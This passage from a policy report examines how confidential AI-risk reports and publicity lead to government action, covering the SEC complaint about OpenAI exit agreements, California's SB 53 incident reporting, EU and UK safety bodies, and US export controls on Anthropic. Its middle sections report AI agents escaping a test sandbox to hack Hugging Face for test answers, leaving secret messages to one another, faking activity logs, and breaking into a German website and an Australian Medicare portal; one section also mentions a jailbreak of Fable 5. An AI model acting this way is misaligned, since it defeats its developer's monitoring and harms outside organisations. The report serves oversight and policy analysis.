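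Every company charged under the rule so far has settled, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out, so no court has decided whether such wording impedes whistleblowers. OpenAI, with far more money than Monolith, could have fought a charge in court.

The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. OpenAI could have complied by dropping the award waiver and adding a clear exception for reports to the SEC, while still forbidding former staff to criticise its safety record in public. Even if the complainants had won completely, they might not have ended the ban on public criticism, which Vox's reporting led OpenAI to drop. But an SEC order could have dealt with the award waiver and the consent requirement, neither of which OpenAI mentioned in the reported parts of its May memo.

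### What the SEC has done since

Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesperson would not confirm that the complaint existed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*. A reply to a complainant does not qualify as even the lowest grade of state action.

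By December 2026 the SEC had not announced any investigation, charge or settlement over the exit agreements. It publishes its settlements under this rule, so it almost certainly has not fined OpenAI (grade 3). A formal investigation (grade 2) is much harder to rule out, because the SEC usually keeps investigations secret and may close them without announcing it.

The SEC could still act, because it generally has five years to seek a fine. For agreements that OpenAI used in the spring of 2024, that period would run into 2029. The SEC issued its Foot Locker order almost two years after the last of the agreements it covered. It has said nothing publicly about OpenAI for two and a half years, which is longer, but not long enough to show that it has dropped the matter.

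A staff shortage may explain part of the delay. Covington's *SEC focused on fraud as actions markedly declined in 2025* (2025) counted 313 standalone enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, the lowest level in ten years, after the agency lost about a fifth of its workforce. The agency also changed leaders when Gensler left in January 2025. The Foot Locker case was the first under this rule since Paul Atkins took over as chair, according to Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog.

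These changes can't explain the first six months, when Gensler was still in charge and the rule was a priority. In September 2024 the SEC settled with seven listed companies over similar agreements, but not with OpenAI. Officials may have thought that OpenAI had already fixed the worst terms, though KBR had also changed its wording and still had to pay a penalty. They may also have preferred to pursue cases where there were public investors to protect.

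The complaint appears to have met three of the four conditions for state action. It reached the SEC, it came with the contracts as evidence, and it concerned a rule that the SEC enforces. If officials did nothing, the most likely reason is that they did not want to spend time on it. The case is a reason not to assume that a well-documented report to the right agency will usually succeed, but it is only one case, and outsiders could not distinguish an unannounced investigation from inaction.

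OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may eventually reveal more. Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A company's public prospectus must describe important legal proceedings, including any that the company knows a government agency is planning. But OpenAI could leave out an investigation likely to end in a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars, because a fine that size would be too small to matter to investors. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), they were concerned about Altman's personal investments, so their request doesn't show that the exit agreements were still attracting official attention.

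### How much the publicity added

Members of Congress were more visibly active than the SEC, but they started only after the Post's story. Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI on 19 and 29 July 2024 and asked for records. On 22 July five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent the company questions about its safety work and asked it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Grassley sent a formal letter on 1 August. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how OpenAI handled whistleblowers, to judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary" (letter quoted in The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record*, 2024).

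All of these were inquiries (grade 1), but the SEC complaint probably did not cause all of them. Warren and Trahan (2024) relied on the exit terms that Vox had revealed in May and on the June open letter. They also attributed to the open letter a remark about losing confidence in OpenAI that does not appear in it and closely resembles Kokotajlo's post about his own resignation. The Schatz group asked about permanent non-disparagement agreements, which had also been public knowledge since May.

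The timing doesn't show whether the Post's report on the complaint prompted the senators' letter, because the paper had published another story the day before, on 12 July. In it, employees said OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. Either story gave senators worried about safety a reason to write to the company.

Grassley's inquiry drew most heavily on the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. The second question makes sense only if staff needed the company's permission to talk to officials, as the complainants alleged. Vox's stories had focused on equity and criticism. So the confidential complaint gave Grassley new information and changed what he asked.

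It is less clear whether Grassley needed the newspaper. He received the letter privately and could have questioned OpenAI without telling anyone. But his office gave the letter to the Post before its first known contact with the company, presumably to put public pressure on OpenAI and the SEC. He had little formal power to use instead. He wrote as the senior Republican on the Budget Committee, but his party was in the Senate minority, so he could not compel the company to answer on his own.

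On 1 August, Grassley's spokesperson said that OpenAI had not yet given his staff the records they wanted, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI told the newspaper that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents. The company had until 15 August to answer Grassley's three questions, but neither side appears to have published a reply.

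The statement about updated documents doesn't show whether the complaint changed anything at OpenAI. The company may not have removed the consent requirement and the award waiver at all, and if it did, the reason could have been either the complaint or the May publicity. Kohn wrote on 1 July that OpenAI was apparently already working on complying with the SEC's rule. If he was right, that work began before his letter became public, and the May reporting is the more likely cause. The release of former staff on 23 May can't have resulted from the complaint, because nobody had filed it yet.

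After the newspaper story, the complaint contributed to at least one congressional inquiry and possibly three. Without the story, its only known result would probably have been a reply from the SEC and perhaps a private letter from Grassley. The publicity led to no visible action by the SEC, the only body involved that could have fined OpenAI. Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but Congress has not passed it.

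Kohn still says the safest way for AI staff to report problems is an anonymous, confidential filing with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). His clients' experience supports him on safety, since the public still does not know who they are more than two years later, whereas Kokotajlo had to assume he would lose his shares if he spoke freely. But Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped free most former employees from the ban on criticism within a week of Vox's first story, and the complaint has no known result of comparable size.

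## Incident reports to California's emergency services office

The people who complained about OpenAI's contracts could go to the SEC only because the contracts raised securities law issues. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) takes confidential reports about AI systems themselves, so it seems a more natural place to send a safety warning, although the legislature designed this channel mainly for companies. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to OES and allows everyone else to do so.

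OES runs an online portal for these reports. Members of the public can use it confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a researcher at a frontier developer can too. But OES is required to review only the reports that developers send, and SB 53's staff protections don't cover reports to OES. The portal is also limited to incidents that have already happened, so someone who thinks a model is about to cause one has nothing to report yet.

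### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

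The first category is slightly narrower here than in SB 53's staff-protection provisions, which also count loss of property. New York and Illinois use the same four categories in their reporting rules.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the first three kinds require actual harm. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report it. Once people have been hurt, officials will often already know. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when neither causes harm.

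The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, however long ago it happened. The 24-hour notice for imminent danger to life can go to the police or another suitable agency, so OES may not be the first to learn of these incidents. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

### What OES learns and what it can do

The report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This hypothetical report would be enough: "On 3 May a frontier model falsified its activity logs while working on our internal code. This qualifies because the model deceived us to avoid monitoring, in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use."

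An official who read that report would not know how long the model's behavior went unnoticed, whether the model had done the same thing before, or whether the company had fixed the problem. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services (OES) no clear power to demand this information. OES's power to write regulations is also narrow, and mostly lets it accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of California's.

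An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but a later version sent them to OES, according to two California State Assembly analyses. As a result, the office that receives the reports is not the one that can go to court over them. If a developer fails to file a report, OES can only tell the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, considered the law's penalties relatively weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act, Fortune (2025) reported.

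Large frontier developers must also send OES confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They could be more useful than the incident reports, because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

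The summaries are also harder for OES to use. Only OES staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the provision that allows incident reports and staff reports to be shared with other parts of government does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security. They add that a company has a reason to assess risk less carefully when its duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum standard.

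The public can't obtain any of these documents through a records request. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions to find out whether companies were complying.

### The Hugging Face breach

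The first large test came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, disclosed that an AI agent working on its own had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help. On 21 July OpenAI announced that a group of its own agents was responsible, some running on an unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and put the models in an isolated environment with no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

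An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. These conversations were private, and it is not publicly known which bodies were involved, what OpenAI told them, or whether the conversations came before its announcement.

An Assembly committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 August at the latest, because the company knew of its role by 21 July.

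### Whether the fourth category applied

Nobody was injured, so the breach could qualify only as deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements and find some doubt about each.

For the incident to be reportable, the agents had to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which resembles cheating. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

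The behaviour also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation meant to elicit "this behavior". Under KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

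The hardest element to meet is the requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Most capability improvements raise potential damage somewhat, so a loose reading of this element would cover too much.

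One can reasonably argue the other side, because the element concerns what an incident shows about future risk, so low damage this time doesn't settle whether it is met. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and the breach involved both. It is unclear whether similar agents could do a billion dollars' worth of damage, and a two-line incident report would not help anyone find out.

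Some of the most relevant evidence appeared only after Snow testified. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation conducted with OpenAI's permission. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

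Falsified logs make the deception element much easier to satisfy. The argument about catastrophic risk may also be stronger, since several hundred agents working together could do more damage than one. OES's conclusion was defensible on 10 August, but the August findings gave it good reason to reconsider.

OES later defended a narrow reading of the law. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature never meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident" to the state. That is true, and it would be a good answer if criminals had stolen OpenAI's customer records. But in this incident the developer's own models escaped its control, and the answer doesn't address the harder question of whether that should have counted as reportable.

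The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends SB 53's general approach in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* because it leaves companies free to experiment and builds rules around demonstrated risks. This argument is more persuasive against compulsory approval of new models than against incident reports. A report of a few sentences takes a company very little effort, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the lighter the duty, the more incidents it can reasonably cover. After July, the risk of agents escaping from a test had also been demonstrated.

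### What a confidential report would have added

In this case, officials would probably have learned very little from a report to OES. It could have arrived as late as 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement, and contained less detail than the statement did. The publicity also led people who understood the problem, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and sceptics, to discuss the breach online. Arnold and Llerena thought this would make further investigation go substantially better. A confidential report would have brought these people's help only if OES had asked for it.

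Confidential reports could have helped more with incidents that companies had not yet made public. The METR and Redwood investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. OpenAI also had the investigators agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a separate May incident in which its agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. Under a broader law, OES might have learned of the irregular activity, the hijacking, or both in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

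Someone at OpenAI presumably knew about the irregular activity in May and could have reported it through the public portal. But that person would have had to explain why the activity qualified as a critical safety incident. OES later decided that even the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, so it would probably have done nothing with the report.

### California's response from August to November

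Public disclosure led to state action fairly quickly. The table lists California's main responses, including the Attorney General's lawsuit.

| Date in 2026 | State action | Grade | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Attorney General announces an investigation of OpenAI | 2 | The Hugging Face breach |
| 10 August | Assembly committee holds a hearing | 1 | The Hugging Face breach |
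| 18 September | Governor orders a review of AI safety law | 1 | Agents hacking other companies, apparent attempts to make bioweapons, and calls for regulation |
| Mid-November | Attorney General sues OpenAI | 3 | Alleged testing of advanced models without adequate safeguards |
| 18 November | Governor publishes the review's recommendations | 1 | Dozens of escapes from test environments, and AI that could build its own successors |

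Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation without needing an SB 53 incident report. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published accounts of the breach, and there is no public sign that a staff member had tipped off his office. Because both accounts came from companies, the first from Hugging Face as the victim, the investigation is strong evidence that publicity can move officials to act but little evidence of what publicity from staff can do. OpenAI's account was also less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face's disclosure had already prompted people to look for the attacker.

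Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records, with little success, according to Mission Local. Politicians could most easily question the companies that had admitted to incidents. Arnold and Llerena observe that a voluntary system exposes companies that share information to more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If OpenAI's experience leads other developers to say less, officials will depend more on staff to tell them what happened.

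In August OpenAI publicly called for a stronger SB 53. This made state action easier, since industry opposition had helped to narrow the bill the year before. OpenAI's leaders had also opposed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener thinks it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. In July he was still calling SB 53 strong, though he told KQED that the work was not finished.

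### The governor's order and recommendations

On 18 September Newsom revived some of the ideas he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with OES and outside experts. One task was to update the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those large developers had recently reported. The other tasks concerned independent inspectors inside AI companies, independent checks on the documents companies must file, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

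The order is grade 1 despite its title, because it directed state agencies to study the law and required nothing of AI companies.

The order's preamble cites as reasons apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that had defeated security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It adds that many Americans and some people in the industry, "including company leaders", had responded by calling for slower development and stricter regulation. The press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what prompted the order.

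*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, a CalMatters article (Kuang, 2026), describes the order as a response to growing public alarm. It mentions the hacking incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic earlier that month. Coxon may have made the order more urgent, but the plan to redefine critical safety incidents came directly from the hacking incidents. OES had just told legislators that the existing definition did not cover the largest one, which gave the governor a specific fault to correct.

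Newsom also signed two AI bills the week before the order. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. AB 1405 was under way well before the breach became public. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill had a committee hearing scheduled for 1 July 2025, more than a year before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The incidents had more to do with the timetable than with the bills themselves, since Newsom's order set 2027 deadlines for putting both laws into practice and his office presented this as speeding them up.

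The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

- baseline safety standards that the state would set for all AI companies;
- independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- wider incident reporting;
- a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
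- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of this binds a company until the legislature passes it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. If the legislature agreed, the new law would be grade 4, and the shutdown power would give California a way to reach grade 5.

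It would also change the odds that a confidential report leads to action. In the illustrative comparison with a public resignation, a confidential warning about danger alone had a 3% chance of leading to action, mainly because the problem had only a 10% chance of falling within the official's power. Raising that 10% to 60% and leaving the other guesses unchanged would make the chance of action 16%, compared with 10% for the public resignation. A shutdown power limited to emergencies might not raise the 10% as far as 60%.

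### How OES should sort the reports

OES does not appear to have said whether it has received any incident reports, from companies or anyone else. Snow's testimony shows only that OES thought OpenAI did not have to file one for this breach. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OES's first annual summary, due in 2027, may not settle this. It need only cover incidents that OES has reviewed, so it could leave out a staff report that OES chose not to review. If it lists no incidents, legislators won't be able to tell whether there were no qualifying incidents or companies failed to report them.

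Widening the definition of a reportable incident would give OES many more reports to review. The governor's office counted "dozens" of recent escapes from test environments, and few of them are likely to meet the current threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies checking it.

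If the reports are meant to provide evidence, OES should rank them by how much an incident changed what officials believed about the risks, as well as by how much harm has already occurred. The Hugging Face breach would rank low on harm, since it caused no injuries and limited losses, but near the top on changing officials' beliefs. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving weight to events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that show a company's safeguards failing.

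They would also match the speed of reporting to the danger. A few severe incidents need an immediate response from law enforcement. For most others, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, a company could fix the problem first and send a full account later. It could combine minor incidents in a periodic report. OES would need staff who can tell these groups apart. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the office, which should help.

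OES can compare reports from staff with what the company has filed. Suppose an employee reports on 1 June that a model deceived its developer in a way that meets the fourth definition, and that managers have known since 10 May. The company's own report was due by 25 May. If OES has not received it, the employee has provided evidence that the company breached SB 53, as well as a warning about the model. The Attorney General can enforce SB 53 against that breach, and California's general whistleblower law would also protect the employee for reporting it. However, OES would need to read the public's reports promptly to notice the mismatch, and the statute does not require it to read them.

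## AI safety institutes and other confidential contacts with government

OES does not have to read an employee's report, so a researcher with an alarming test result might prefer to tell an AI safety institute. Governments also have less formal private contacts with AI companies, including phone calls between executives and cabinet secretaries, one of which preceded the strongest US action of 2026.

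### What the three main bodies can do

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has given it no powers of its own, so it tests only what companies choose to show it, though that can be a lot. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the institute, the US government and private groups, which attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The institute could have reported concerns about the results to the company or ministers, but it could not have stopped the release.

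CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, is in much the same position and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant "jailbreaks" (ways around those safeguards). CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, although another part of the Commerce Department runs export controls.

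The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has far more power because the AI Act gives it a legal basis. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, with access to source code on request. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Before then, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June.

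| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | AI Act |
| What companies provide | Voluntary access to models | Voluntary access to models and safeguards | Compulsory information, and access for evaluations |
| Protection for staff who report to it | Conditional, under general whistleblowing law | Some, mainly under state laws | Yes, under the employment laws of EU countries |
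| Power over companies | None | None of its own | Can restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

### Reporting to the British institute

British whistleblowing law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, makes it easiest to report outside the company to a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other official on a government list. The AI Security Institute does not appear to be on that list. The Information Commissioner is, but only for matters such as data protection. Members of the House of Commons are also on it, for matters that another listed body covers.

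The Act may still protect a British researcher who tells the institute. It covers information about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and sets no minimum number of casualties. When the recipient isn't on the list, the researcher must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must behave reasonably. Usually the researcher must also have told the employer first, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up.

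Someone at Google DeepMind in London who has already warned a manager could probably meet this test. The same rules can protect a disclosure to a newspaper, but a tribunal must consider who received the information, and it would probably find a government testing body a more reasonable recipient. Adding the institute to the list would remove most of the uncertainty, but the institute could still only pass the warning to ministers or ask the company for another test.

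### The EU's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched an online whistleblower tool in late November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to AI providers, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office has a separate complaint tool for everyone else (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). Having separate tools should help officials pick out reports from insiders.

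Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that users would have no legal protection until August 2026, when the EU Whistleblower Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models before then either. So an employee who used the tool in spring 2026 took a personal risk to inform an office that could do little with the information.

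The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool or what officials did with their reports. It has not publicly credited any investigation to a report made through it. This is only weak evidence that the tool has failed, since the office would want to protect a source and has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

The AI Office is better placed than OES to hide an informant. It reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026), and an employee who answers an official's questions doesn't appear to have volunteered anything. It also questions many companies at once. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 of them (Borak, 2026), so a company could not have told from receiving one whether a tip had prompted it. Random inspections have a similar effect in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

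### What prompted the order of 12 June

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the US government partly by chance. Amazon researchers found the jailbreak within days of the model's release on 9 June and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with people on several sides. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

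The government's testing does not seem to have prompted the order. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice of the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later said that CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". No published account mentions a warning from Anthropic's staff, though a confidential one could easily have gone unreported.

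But Amazon's call only partly explains the order, because parts of the government already wanted to act. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The government suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denied any connection to the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

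By Anthropic's account, the evidence was modest. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same code, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

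The two sides also disagree about what happened on the day. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. If the official's version is right, a more compliant company would have withdrawn the models when asked, and the public record would show a voluntary company decision instead of a grade 5 state action.

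If an Anthropic safety researcher had found the same jailbreak and told the Commerce Department, SB 53 might not have protected them. The evidence behind the year's strongest US action was a few minor software flaws, which would hardly have met the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The researcher would also have lacked Jassy's access to the Treasury secretary and had no rival companies calling to support the claim.

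### How far officials stretched their powers

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence. The government does not publish these letters, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. They usually concern dealings with particular parties that may be linked to weapons of mass destruction. Lawfare called the order the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the controls were not designed for models that people use over the internet.

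Officials can therefore gain power over a problem by stretching an old law, if they want to act strongly enough. In the illustrative percentages for the San Francisco memo, legal power and willingness to act were separate conditions. They were probably linked in the June case, so a confidential warning about a lawful danger seems more likely to lead to action if it reaches federal officials who are already worried. Such a warning is less promising if it goes to California's Attorney General, whose office has no comparable power to stretch.

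The secrecy of these letters could also cause researchers to undercount successful staff reports. Anthropic could not have concealed the loss of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. If a staff report led the Commerce Department to send a similar letter about an unreleased model, the public might never learn of the report or the order.

As written, the order also shut out the UK institute's own testers. A government that relies on voluntary access to American models can lose it suddenly, which would make it harder for the institute to check a British employee's report about a model.

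### The unpublished testing framework

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models for assessment. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

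Companies soon had reason to treat the requests as orders. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

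The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

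Secrecy about what a company has agreed to show the government makes staff reports less likely. An engineer who doesn't know the terms can't tell whether managers are withholding something. Even with a copy of the agreement, the engineer might find that the company had broken a voluntary promise rather than a law, and California's general whistleblower statute would not cover a report of that.

Anthropic's staff know a little more than staff at other developers, because Reuters saw the letter that lifted the controls and nothing similar is public for other companies. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The department could bring back the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. So an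 employee who knew that Anthropic had concealed a serious attack could report it to a department that had already reserved the power to act. It's still unclear whether the law would protect that employee.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how slowly a confidential company report can travel. The company had asked an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

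Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament in November, at a senator's request:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
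| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for most of the delay. It took 54 days to notice the incident, which it found in a review of billions of agent runs, and another 29 to tell the agency. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost a day and a half. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, and OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

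The private email led Services Australia to investigate the flaw and strengthen its defences before the public knew, but fixing a government website is not state action towards OpenAI. The breach also led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies (grade 1), and it strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government hopes to introduce in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected.

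It is hard to separate the effect of OpenAI's email from that of publicity. The prime minister's office had known about the breach for only about four days when the story became public, and the messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. They were responding to a private report but expected voters to hear about it soon, which gave them a motive to act that an employee's confidential tip might not.

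### The European Commission's questions

The Commission also heard from the companies in private. On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's was the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's involved a Claude model that had attacked three outside organisations during testing. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said the companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

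The Commission could not have fined either company in July because its powers began in August. The requests to more than 30 companies followed within weeks. The law's timetable therefore explains the timing of the first formal step at least as well as the private reports or the publicity do.

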